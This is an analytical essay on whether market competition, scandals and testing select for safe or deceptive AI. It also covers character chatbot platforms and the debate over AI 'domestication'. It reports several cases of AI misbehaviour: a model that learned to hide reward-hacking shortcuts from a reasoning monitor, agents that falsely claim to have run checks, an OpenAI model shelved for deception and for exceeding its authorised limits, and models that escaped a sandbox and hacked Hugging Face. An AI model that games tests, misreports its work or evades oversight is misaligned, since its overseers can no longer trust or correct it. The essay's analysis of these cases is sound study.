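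Another difficulty is that the statement's central charge isn't bad news for everyone. Constantin reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) that the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of pitching self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. An investor who cares only about profit may well be pleased to learn that the company is racing to build it first. A reputation for caution can even be a disadvantage. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026).

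Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes the offering will make safety more attractive. He said that if Anthropic can make the right choices on safety and still be very successful, others in the industry "will be inspired to do the same". Whether they are depends on what they think made Anthropic successful. If they credit its coding skill, as the spending data suggest they should, they will copy that rather than its choices on safety.

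### Visible and hidden misbehavior

A scandal needs misbehavior that people can see, ideally in a screenshot. Suppose that assistant A misbehaves in 100 out of a million conversations and that every case is obvious, such as praising Hitler. Assistant B misbehaves in 1,000 out of a million, but only 1% of its cases are obvious, because it mostly claims to have done work it hasn't. A produces 100 potential scandals and B produces ten. If public anger is proportional to the misbehavior people see, A attracts ten times as much anger as B despite misbehaving a tenth as often.

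A company can reduce visible failures by making the model misbehave less or by making its misbehavior harder to notice. Outsiders who only count embarrassing screenshots can't tell which happened, and the company may not know either.

In October 2026, Google described a small example from training. Its reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to this written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

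The model soon discussed shortcuts much less. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

- Wording related to shortcuts fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts rose by 26%.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If we treat the 26% as a rise in the number of shortcuts, which is only an approximation, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46, while openly discussed ones fell from about 89 to about 80. Someone who monitored the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have seen fewer shortcuts, even though the total had risen.

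In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the amount of discussion stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the silence. But the run was small, and no released model came from it. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

This finding is about training and applies to scandals only by analogy. Gradient descent adjusted the model toward whatever avoided the penalty, whether or not that fixed the problem the penalty was meant to correct. People who respond to a scandal know what they are trying to fix and can check whether a repair fixed the underlying problem. Most quick repairs after scandals don't involve training, so they can't teach a model to hide anything.

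The analogy is much closer when a company uses complaints to train its model. If raters mark down obvious compliments, for example, training may remove the compliments but leave the less noticeable habit of agreeing with everything.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

Developers can look for hidden misbehavior before the public encounters it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

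*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorized limits, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions. Customers would have had trouble catching the second fault, because an agent that falsely reports having checked its work seems more reliable than one that admits it didn't, at least until something breaks. OpenAI therefore used its tests to reject the model for a trait that a public scandal might have taken a long time to expose, and that some buyers might have rewarded in the meantime.

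OpenAI gave up something by doing this, since it had expected the model to power ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. But the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was already in Arena's rankings by late November, so the decision seems to have set OpenAI back by weeks rather than a generation of models. It's also unclear how much of OpenAI's motive was concern for the public rather than for its reputation. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some model work over safety while Anthropic was not, and that both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

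Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. If OpenAI had decided to release Astra 6.1, nobody outside the company would have had to approve it. A company with less money or a more dangerous rival might use a lower standard, and its customers would have no easy way to find out.

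Tests also have blind spots. Suppose a developer has ten candidate models, five of them deceptive, and a test that catches four of the five and rejects no honest ones. Six candidates pass, and one of those is deceptive, so the deceptive share falls from 50% to about 17%. But the test can't detect the remaining candidate's deception, and if the developer builds the next generation from that candidate, the same test may catch nothing. A reward-seeking model would be especially likely to pass.

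### Tests, staff and rules that outlast a scandal

Scandals can change what companies check for long after the public has forgotten them. After the trouble over GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI added a release test for it and brought in mental health experts. A permanent test affects every later candidate model, while a quick change to a system prompt may leave the trait in place.

OpenAI's 2026 models are a more recent example. After an incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring, and strengthen its alignment training and thresholds. It held back some larger training runs until it had set higher safety and security requirements, and restarted the largest on August 28. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use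 it. A month after the restart, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. We can't tell whether it would have released the model under its old rules, but the order of events is consistent with the incident having made its release standards stricter.

Regulators can make such checks compulsory. In the Grok case, Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). A company with this duty can get into trouble for failing to look for a harm, so it has a reason to search for problems that are still hidden.

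Even incomplete reforms can help outsiders. xAI began publishing Grok's instructions in May 2025, after a scandal in which Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Publishing them didn't prevent Grok's antisemitic posts two months later, but it let journalists find the "politically incorrect" instruction within days instead of relying on the company's explanation.

New tests mostly cover the failure that prompted them, though. A test for hateful posts wouldn't have caught Bing's declarations of love, and a test for flattery wouldn't have caught Grok's images. Companies can also abandon voluntary rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to the Center for AI Safety. By then it had much more business to lose by pausing than when it made the commitments. X can't drop its duties under British and European law in the same way, however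 popular the images were with its users.

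## Which personas spread on character chatbot platforms

On a character platform, users write the personas that a chatbot plays and publish them for others to talk to. An assistant that hundreds of millions of people use, by contrast, comes from one company, which can repair or withdraw it after a scandal. The best-known character platform, Character.AI, had more than 20 million monthly users and 18 million characters in 2025. In *Beyond Her* (2026), it accounts for 33.1% of the reported use of role-play companions.

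### How users create and find characters

To create a character on Character.AI, a user needs only a name and a greeting, the message that opens each conversation. The user can add a tagline, a description of up to 500 letters, and a definition of up to 32,000, which can include a life story, rules of behavior or sample dialogue. The company's language model then generates the character's replies. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) found that only 33% of characters had a long description and 4% had a definition. The model therefore has to generate most characters from a greeting and whatever it learned in training about, say, a famous anime hero.

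Characters are public unless their creators choose otherwise. Users find them through curated categories such as "Featured" and a search function that highlights trending characters, according to *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026). Character.AI also sends people emails from characters they haven't tried (*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, 2026). On the 16 platforms studied in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025), a typical profile page shows how many chats or messages a character has received, and most platforms let people filter characters by gender and adult content.

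Character chatbot platforms have far more variation than the market for general models, because a user can write a new character in minutes while a company needs months to train a new model. Anyone can copy a popular character just as easily by pasting its name and greeting into a new one and changing a detail. The full definition is usually hidden, so imitators have to guess at it.

It is harder to show how much creators copy each other, because the large studies of Character.AI counted common themes and fandoms but didn't trace where characters came from. Two possessive mafia boss characters may both be based on an earlier one, or their creators may have read the same romance novels.

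Characters on the same platform often share a model, so users are mostly choosing between the texts that define the characters, much as in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, where the agents differed only in their prompts. But a company that trained its model on users' chats could spread the habits of popular characters to all the others. Some users complain of something like this. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reddit user who gave a character a single compliment and "she immediately proposed". Training on popular romantic chats could produce this habit, but so could training on romantic fiction.

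### The most popular characters

Lee and Joseph collected about 3 million characters between July 2024 and January 2025. Half of them had 373 interactions or fewer, while 1.6% drew more than 80% of all interactions. These were the ten most popular:

| Character | Chats | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Scaramouche | 457 million | Video game villain |
| Sukuna | 333 million | Anime villain |
| Levi Ackerman | 286 million | Anime soldier |
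| Alice the Bully | 259 million | School bully |
| Ghost | 235 million | Video game soldier |
| Katsuki Bakugo | 234 million | Anime hero |
| Billionaire CEO | 215 million | Rich stranger |
| Isekai narrator | 210 million | Storyteller for fantasy adventures |
| Psychologist | 197 million | Therapist |
| Itoshi Rin | 182 million | Anime athlete, as the user's boyfriend |

Six of the ten personas come from existing fiction, and several are rude from the start. Sukuna, for example, greets users with "Bow down before me, you fool." The Psychologist instead asks what brings the user here.

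These counts don't show how many people each character attracted. Lee and Joseph describe the figure as chats, while Kieserman and colleagues describe the site's interaction count as messages exchanged. If it counts messages, a character with a few devoted users can look as popular as one with thousands of casual users.

At least a quarter of the English-language characters in Lee and Joseph's data came from an identifiable fictional world or real-life fandom, and possibly more than half. Animated series accounted for 39% of interactions with these characters and video games for 17%. Other common themes included school crushes, arranged marriages, troubled boyfriends and therapy. Some greetings let users rehearse coming out as transgender, and others cast users as autistic people whose partners comfort them. Annotators rated the user as less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of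 a sample of greetings and more powerful in 16.8%.

### What people create and what they use

Kieserman and colleagues provide the best comparison of the characters people create with those they talk to. They collected 5.76 million characters between April and August 2025, then analyzed 1,000 chosen at random and 1,468 of the most popular, all in English. The typical randomly chosen character had 796 interactions, while the typical popular one had 28.8 million.

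| Feature of the description | Random characters | Popular characters |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 51% | 63% |
| Unequal power | 16% | 26% |
| Obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 9% | 18% |
| Violence or abuse | 12% | 22% |
| Organized crime | 3% | 8% |
| School setting | 14% | 20% |
| Existing fandom | 57% | 39% |

The categories overlap, so one character, such as a jealous mafia boss, can count in several rows. Unhealthy attachment is twice as common among popular characters as among random ones, and violence is nearly twice as common. But most of the popular characters have neither trait, and the violent ones aren't always violent toward the user.

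Fandom characters are less common among popular characters, even though they fill most of Lee and Joseph's top ten. This may be because thousands of fans write their own versions of the same hero and only a few versions become popular. The later sample also missed some popular franchises, such as Harry Potter, which may have lowered the fandom share.

Popular characters may have fuller descriptions, which would give researchers more features to find. Descriptions specified a gender for 88% of popular characters and 76% of random ones. That difference is too small to easily explain a doubling of unhealthy attachment, and dangerous situations were equally common in both groups, at 10%.

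### Why popularity doesn't measure harm

People have long enjoyed fiction about dangerous lovers without wanting such a partner in real life. Julia Kieserman said in NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions* that the chatbot characters generally seem closer to fan fiction than to a replacement for companionship. On Reddit, one user described using characters to practice handling situations that had triggered mental health episodes, and others said characters helped them get past writer's block.

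Other users felt unable to stop. Some posted screenshots showing 19 or more hours of use in a day. One who averaged almost seven hours had hoped the characters would cure loneliness but found they made it worse. People who post about addiction aren't typical users, so these accounts can't show how common the problem is. High message counts can also reflect pressure from the chatbot, since several companion apps try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye.

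Rankings create demand as well as measure it. Suppose two equally appealing characters start with one chat each, and each new user picks one with a probability equal to its share of the chats so far. There is a 50% chance that one will eventually have more than three quarters of the chats, purely through early luck.

This kind of luck should mostly average out over 1,468 characters, so it can't easily explain why obsessive characters are overrepresented. But a platform may promote a whole type of character, and creators may then write more characters like those they see on the front page. A platform could measure the effect of this promotion by showing some users the same characters in random order.

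### Cruel characters, kind characters and safety

Wei and colleagues tested whether popular characters are less safe. On each of the 16 platforms, they asked the 100 most popular characters and 100 others from the default listing the same 5,000 questions, designed to draw out harmful answers. On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers 65.1% of the time, compared with 17.7% for general models such as GPT-4o.

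Popular characters did worse on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. The largest gaps were about 10 percentage points. Cruel or corrupt characters scored about 13 points worse than their platform's average, while humble and optimistic ones scored about 10 points better.

This doesn't mean that users choose characters for their unsafe answers. Few people chat with an anime villain to get advice on committing fraud. They may like the villain's menace and get the bad advice along with it, much as people could choose a model for its coding skill and get flattery too. A platform could test this by training its model to keep the villain's manner but refuse to give real criminal advice. If the villain stayed just as popular, the platform could make it safer without losing users. Wei and colleagues don't call for an end to unsafe characters, because fiction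 with only good characters would lack depth.

Kind characters can also be dangerous, especially to people in distress. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Character.AI with nine simulated users in 25 scenarios and rated 35.7% of the replies harmful. Harm was most frequent when characters supported or mirrored users who expressed risky intentions or harmful beliefs, and open hostility was a less common cause.

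*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared three Character.AI personas in simulated crises. A conversation counted as highly harmful if it contained at least five warning signs. This was true of 92.5% of conversations with the therapist, 86.7% with the bully and 85.0% with the friend. The rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were between 10% and 23%. The therapist label did not make conversations safer, although a user could sensibly choose it over the bully.

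These tests measure what happens when a vulnerable person talks to a character, but not how often such conversations happen. They suggest that counting abusive characters is a poor way to estimate harm, because it misses supportive characters that agree with a user's worst ideas.

### Harmful characters and moderation

Some creators make characters that most platforms prohibit. *Character Flaws*, published in March 2025 by Graphika, a company that analyzes online networks, examines characters that portray sexualized minors, encourage eating disorders or self-harm, or are based on violent extremists and school shooters. CyberScoop reported that Graphika had found at least 10,000 chatbots advertised as sexualized minors. This count doesn't show how many people used them.

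The groups behind these characters existed long before language models. According to Graphika, their members work together on Reddit, 4chan and Discord to refine characters and get around safeguards. When a platform removes a character, its makers can post an altered version, and the versions that filters miss stay up.

Basic filters miss many harmful personas. Kieserman and colleagues found that Character.AI blocked some slurs and profanity by keyword but hosted a character openly described as a pedophile. They reported the character, and it was still there several months later. Futurism reported in March 2026 that the site still hosted characters modeled on real mass shooters.

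A character with a harmless description can still produce harmful conversations. Adult researchers working with ParentsTogether Action used accounts registered to children and recorded 296 instances of grooming or sexual exploitation by characters with adult personas. Moderators who read only descriptions can't catch this harm, because it appears in what the model writes later.

Character.AI has also restricted what its model may write, and many users objected. In the Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues studied, people complained far more often about too little sexual content than too much. Strict rules on one site may send these users to less regulated ones such as JanitorAI, which had 102.8 million monthly visits in Wei and colleagues' data. Wei and colleagues give Character.AI's total only as more than 100 million.

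### Limits on minors

Character.AI announced in late October 2025 that it would bar minors from open-ended chats, and the ban took effect in November. Lee and Joseph cite an estimate that more than half of the site's users were 24 or younger. But *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* says age limits are weakly enforced, since young people can sign up with a false age.

Both large surveys of Character.AI's characters predate the ban, so they don't measure its effects. If the ban kept teenagers out, school settings and classroom crushes should have lost some of their share of conversations. If they didn't, either teenagers were still getting in or adults liked them just as much as teenagers did.

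Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 American state bills on chatbot safety by August. Ambrose, who works at a technology policy think tank, argues that blanket bans and age verification repeat ineffective approaches from social media, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

Character.AI was bankrupt by October 2026, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. The bankruptcy doesn't show that people stopped wanting the company's characters. The blogger Markus Brinsa writes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package including the app and users' chat histories. If the sale goes through, the buyer will get years of evidence about what keeps people talking.

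### The "spiral" personas

Personas can also spread without a character platform. In one Reddit community for people with AI partners, 36.7% used ChatGPT and 2.6% used Character.AI, according to *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025). A persona on a general assistant has no public profile or popularity count, so it spreads only if users share it elsewhere.

Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes users who did this. They believed that they had awakened a conscious being in their chatbot, usually GPT-4o, and posted its writings online. The writings returned again and again to spirals, recursion and AI consciousness, so Lopez called the characters "spiral personas". Users shared two kinds of text that helped them spread:

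- "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked.
- "Spores" are longer records of one particular persona, which a user can load into a new chat or another company's model.

Some users also posted manifestos in the hope that developers would train future models on them. Prompts vary, people repost some more than others, and the copies resemble the originals, so selection can occur without any company choosing which personas spread. A persona that encourages its user to post has an advantage over an equally absorbing one that does not.

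Lopez found almost no cases of spiral personas before January 2025 and a sharp rise in early April. That timing suggests the cause was OpenAI's March 27 update rather than HH, the flattering version from late April. The version that replaced HH also dated from late March, so if Lopez is right, withdrawing HH probably left the cause in place. Activity declined in August, around the time OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, although new cases continued to appear.

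The evidence comes from a manual search of hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. It shows that the pattern exists, but not how many people it affected. The search was also more likely to find personas whose users post a lot, so it can't show that most spiral personas encourage posting. Lopez reports that drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were common among these users, but there was no comparison group. Similar themes might come from copied prompts or from the same model responding similarly to similar people, and Lopez leaves open which explanation is right for at least one recurring theme.

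The comparison with parasites is more contentious. Lopez applies it only to personas that harm their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, and considers most of the personas harmful in this way. One commenter objected that the essay neglects what users believe. Someone who thinks a chatbot is conscious and in trouble has an understandable reason to post its messages, just as a Christian has a reason to share the Bible. Lopez replied that good intentions don't rule out parasitism, and that many users also acted from a sense of importance that the AI had encouraged. The objection still matters for prediction, because knowing that a text spreads doesn't tell us why people chose that text.

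Later writing has mostly debated the interpretation. *Persona Parasitology* asks what the comparison with parasites would predict. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) praises the fieldwork and disputes two of its claims. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes the same search of Reddit accounts, so it isn't independent confirmation. AI companies could provide better evidence by searching their logs for known seed prompts. Users often paste these prompts word for word, so the companies could count how many people tried each one, how many kept using the persona, and which altered versions spread furthest.

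## Whether the market breeds human-friendly AI

Companies and customers may be breeding AI to suit themselves, as people have long done with animals and plants. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would act on AI like natural selection and favor selfish, power-seeking systems. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in 2024 that AI development looks more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild.

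### The domestication argument

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions for selection. But a kennel meets them as well as a wolf pack does, and the two produce very different animals. Their argument has four steps:

1. People control which models reproduce. A model "reproduces" when a company develops, approves and releases a successor. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.
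2. People choose with foresight. Engineers can predict some of what a change will do, and they can reject a system for what it might do later.
3. People want AI that is docile and helpful. Developers will try to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness, deceit or a hunger for power.
4. Competition therefore rewards whatever satisfies customers, regulators and safety tests. Even if it is ruthless, selfish systems have no obvious advantage.

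Here, an AI is selfish if its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Wild animals evolve to protect themselves because those that fail to do so leave fewer offspring. Dogs that attack people leave fewer offspring because their owners kill them or keep them from breeding.

Boudry and Friederich think nobody has yet made a compelling case that market competition will produce selfish AI, but they don't promise that it will produce safe AI. Domestication can also select for dangerous traits, as when breeders select dogs for viciousness or an army keeps its most lethal AI systems.

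Boudry and Friederich's best example of competition favoring safety is aviation. Flying has become much safer over decades of hard competition between airlines, because passengers care about crashes and regulators enforce standards. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses, and so more ways to go wrong, and engineers understand much less about how it works. They compare this limited understanding to that of plant breeders before genetics, whose new potato varieties sometimes turned out to be poisonous.

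Not all biologists agree that human control makes a species domestic. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, write that domestic species have emerged from more kinds of interaction than this view allows. If they are right, AI's resemblance to a domestic species doesn't guarantee that anyone controls it.

### Customers as breeders

Tyler Cowen argued on Marginal Revolution in March 2026 that a model multiplies if it pleases its buyer. His argument relies on customers rather than far-sighted designers. He thinks the two traits this favors, usefulness and sycophancy, are already visible in the data.

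Cowen contrasts people buying AI with people choosing mates. Some women may prefer "cads", men who sleep around. This preference can survive even though these men are bad for them, because the sons they have together may also sleep around and so spread the women's genes. Cowen sees nothing comparable in the market for AI.

A harmful taste can survive in a market without being hereditary. Buying a chatbot doesn't produce children who like the same chatbot, but the taste can persist if buyers enjoy the product and either don't connect it with the harm or connect it too late.

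Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder has a goal in mind, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Developers do some of both. Customers almost always select unconsciously, since they rarely renew a subscription to shape the next generation of AI. The domestication argument is therefore stronger when it claims that humans control the selection than when it claims that they foresee the results. Developers also don't always act on the foresight they have. OpenAI released HH despite its staff's doubts.

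### Many breeders and later stages of selection

The main reply to Boudry and Friederich came in April 2026 from two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider breeding by people less dangerous than evolution in open "ecosystem" settings, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. But they doubt that people will stay in control of the breeding.

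One of their objections is that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. They write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that breeding has nearly always worked this way. Thousands of people, often without any plan, produced the crop varieties and dog breeds of the Middle Ages. He adds that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce a single type of AI, selfish or otherwise. He made a shorter version of this case in a commentary in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, which had published the original paper.

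Different tastes produce variety only in the traits that people disagree about. Dog breeders wanted different sizes and coats, but hardly any wanted a dog that bit its owner. AI companies also seem to share some preferences, since every model in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey favored the user's leaning.

Open-weight models also weaken the claim that people control reproduction. OpenAI could withdraw HH within days because it ran every copy. A company that lets people download a model can still decide what its successor will be like, but it can't recall the copies. Open-weight models now handle most of OpenRouter's tokens.

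Müller and colleagues also object that selection continues after a developer releases a model. The developer may select for docility, but platforms that use the model may select for "engagement, virality, or evasion of filters", and attackers may select for skill at hacking. This later selection could bring back traits the developer had removed.

Boudry concedes that this happens and can do harm, but points out that people are still doing the breeding. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible, and the harm came from their pursuit of profit, not from blind evolution. Müller and colleagues had asked who was really in control when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicant. Boudry thinks describing the plants as manipulating us adds nothing, just as it would add nothing to say that poodle genes manipulate people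 into liking fluffy dogs.

Boudry is right that none of this makes a chatbot selfish, but he also concedes in his reply that domesticated AI can be bad for its users. Someone who can't stop using a companion app may care little whether a profit motive or blind evolution made it that way, but the cause greatly affects the remedy, because governments can tax, sue or regulate a company.

### Selecting for intelligence

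Farmers have bred cows for milk and corn for bigger ears, and neither trait helps them escape human control. AI companies select for cognitive ability, and Müller and colleagues warn that this closes the cognitive gap that lets people stay in control. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, published by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, breeding has made animals more controllable over thousands of years, but selecting AI for intelligence would make it more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

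Boudry responds with the example of chess computers. For decades, programmers have selected them for playing strength, and they now far outplay every grandmaster, but they are no harder to control. In his view, a desire to survive or dominate would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example is good evidence that greater ability doesn't by itself make a system more likely to resist control. It is weaker evidence about whether a system could resist, because a chess program can only choose moves. Customers pay for agents that can plan for hours, use passwords and find ways around obstacles, and an agent could use the same skills to get around a safeguard. A commenter on one of Boudry's later essays cited OpenAI models that broke out of a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, and argued that a system could do this without malice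 if it were very competent at whatever it was pursuing.

How quickly control erodes depends on how strongly capability and controllability are correlated, and on how much developers care about controllability. Suppose a developer repeatedly picks the most capable of eight candidates, and capability has a correlation of −0.2 with controllability. Each round then lowers controllability by about 0.28 standard deviations on average. If the developer also scores controllability and gives it more than a fifth of the weight of capability, controllability rises on average instead. Shepherds similarly bred dogs that were clever and also came when called.

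This works only if the developer can measure controllability. In a July reply to Boudry's commentary, Müller and colleagues wrote that people will have to judge complex AI by its visible behavior, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If the test in the example has a correlation of only 0.5 with real controllability, and its errors are random, the developer has to give it twice the weight to break even. If the least controllable models are the best at passing the test, giving it more weight favors those models.

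Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that people will probably have to judge AI by its visible behavior, and that doing so carries some risk. But dog breeders selected for visible traits for millennia without knowing anything about genetics.

However, a breeder's mistake affects one litter at first, while a company may release the same model to hundreds of millions of people. A test of 30,000 conversations has a 97% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one conversation per million. In a product with 100 million conversations a day, that fault would appear about 100 times a day.

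### Whether deception can pay

Breeders can select against a trait only if they can see it. Müller and colleagues argue that models are already competent at deception, and that hidden triggers for bad behavior can survive ordinary safety training. If so, developers can't reliably tell which systems are safe.

Boudry and Friederich had anticipated part of this objection. They agreed that an AI that was already selfish, and understood how people were selecting it, would have a reason to hide its motives. But they thought this argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without its designers noticing and selecting against it.

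The circularity is easy to avoid if the motive comes from training instead of the market, as with the schemers in Redwood Research's essay. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside because they aren't Darwinian. That is reasonable in a paper about natural selection, but a customer would face the same danger whether the motive came from training or from the market.

In his later reply, Boudry doubts that current models deceive anyone in the full sense. They learned from human writing, so a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, just as it will write a declaration of love in a romance. He also argues that deception currently reduces a model's chances of having successors, because companies retrain models that deceive.

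His explanation fits invented scenarios better than ordinary work. Arena found leading models claiming to have run checks they hadn't run, in sessions where people had simply asked them to do a job. Retraining also selects only against deception that companies discover.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argued that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether the deception comes from evolution or from training. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that deception in biology always benefits something. A moth doesn't know that its wing markings are deceptive, but the genes for them spread because the markings fool predators. He thinks a language model doesn't benefit in this way, because how well it deceives people has no effect on its future spread.

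That seems wrong for models that companies sell. Suppose two agents do equally good work, but one falsely claims to have checked everything. If customers believe the claim and renew more often, false reporting spreads for much the same reason the moth's markings did. The agent doesn't have to want anything for this to happen.

It is unclear whether this happens in practice. Agents that make false reports sell well, but customers may be buying them for their coding skill. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deception, which is what Boudry would expect a breeder to do.

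### Dogs and cigarettes

People shaped both companion dogs and cigarettes, and chose them largely because they liked them, but the results for the choosers were very different.

The people who choose a dog usually live with it, so they soon learn whether it bites and whether it comes when called, and they are usually the ones who suffer if it is dangerous. If a dog attacks someone, according to Human Progress, its owners have it put down or at least don't let it breed. Over many generations, this selection gave people an animal that is mostly safe to have around children. It worked less well against faults that are harder to see. For example, people who liked flat faces bred pugs and bulldogs that often have trouble breathing.

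Cigarettes fit the domestication argument well. People controlled every stage of their production, and the companies had plenty of foresight. As the argument would predict, competition between tobacco companies never produced a cigarette that resists human control or seeks its own survival, but it did produce a product that kills a large share of its regular users.

Smokers get the pleasure within seconds and the disease decades later, and many find it very hard to quit by the time they want to. Cigarette companies competed on taste, image and price. Smoking declined in many countries after medical research, taxes, advertising bans and lawsuits changed what people knew and what companies could do.

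The main difference between the two cases is whether people notice the harm while they can still easily choose something else. AI products vary a lot in this respect:

| Product | What the user notices quickly | What takes longer to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Companion dog | Affection, biting, disobedience | Inherited illness |
| Cigarette | Taste, relief from craving | Addiction, lung disease |
| Coding agent | Whether the program runs | Hidden faults, checks that never happened |
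| Chatbot giving personal advice | Warmth, agreement | Whether the advice was good |

Chatbots resemble cigarettes in the incentives their makers face. A company can profit from a product even when people want it more than it benefits them, and competitors have no reason to fix a harm that customers don't notice. There is no evidence that chatbots do nearly as much harm as cigarettes. In the four-week British trial, a relationship-seeking AI made people more attached to it but did not worsen their emotional health.

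### Competition to build better tests

Competition might also improve the tools people use to choose between models. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release new models has given companies a strong incentive to develop better ways of checking them.

Rinehart's example is Petri, an automated auditor. One AI model holds long, realistic conversations with the model being tested to try to draw out deception, sycophancy, sabotage and other bad behavior, and another model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said Petri gave the company its first "alignment metric to hill-climb on", a score that developers can improve step by step. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 while models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress, but he writes that xAI is "a different story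 altogether".

Boudry calls this "domestication working as advertised". It is evidence that developers select against bad behavior once they can measure it, but weaker evidence that competition is the reason, because the same companies also faced scandals, lawsuits and pressure from their own staff. xAI competed in the same market without making the same progress, and it still won a Pentagon agreement days after Grok praised Hitler.

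A score that developers try to raise is also a selection criterion, and models may learn to do well on the test without improving elsewhere, much as the model in Google's accidental experiment learned to take shortcuts silently. Petri tests behavior across many situations, so it should be harder to get a good score by changing a few words. But a reward-seeking model could still behave well whenever it recognized an audit.

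Rinehart acknowledges that nothing guarantees the trend will continue as models become more capable. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra supports both his caution and his main point, since the model was too deceptive to release but OpenAI's tests caught the deception.

Müller and colleagues want regulators to make such checks routine, so that deception becomes a disadvantage. They also propose licensing, audits and staged releases, according to The Brighter Side of News. Boudry is open to regulation but warns that excessive precaution can also do harm. For example, he blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from pollution, because people burned fossil fuels instead. He does support a ban on releasing AI that can copy itself without human control.

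### Pleasant, beneficial and correctable

"Friendly" can mean at least three things. An AI is pleasant if people like using it, and beneficial if it serves their considered interests. It is correctable if people can find out what it is doing wrong and stop, change or replace it. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems with a slight edge "in serving us better" to multiply. That could mean pleasing us or doing us good, and the market selects much more directly for pleasing us.

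The argument gives good support to the claim that AI will become pleasant, because customers keep what they like. Exceptions include software that an employer chooses and its staff have to use. Pleasant AI needn't be flattering, since the experiments on flattery had mixed results and some users left ChatGPT because it flattered them.

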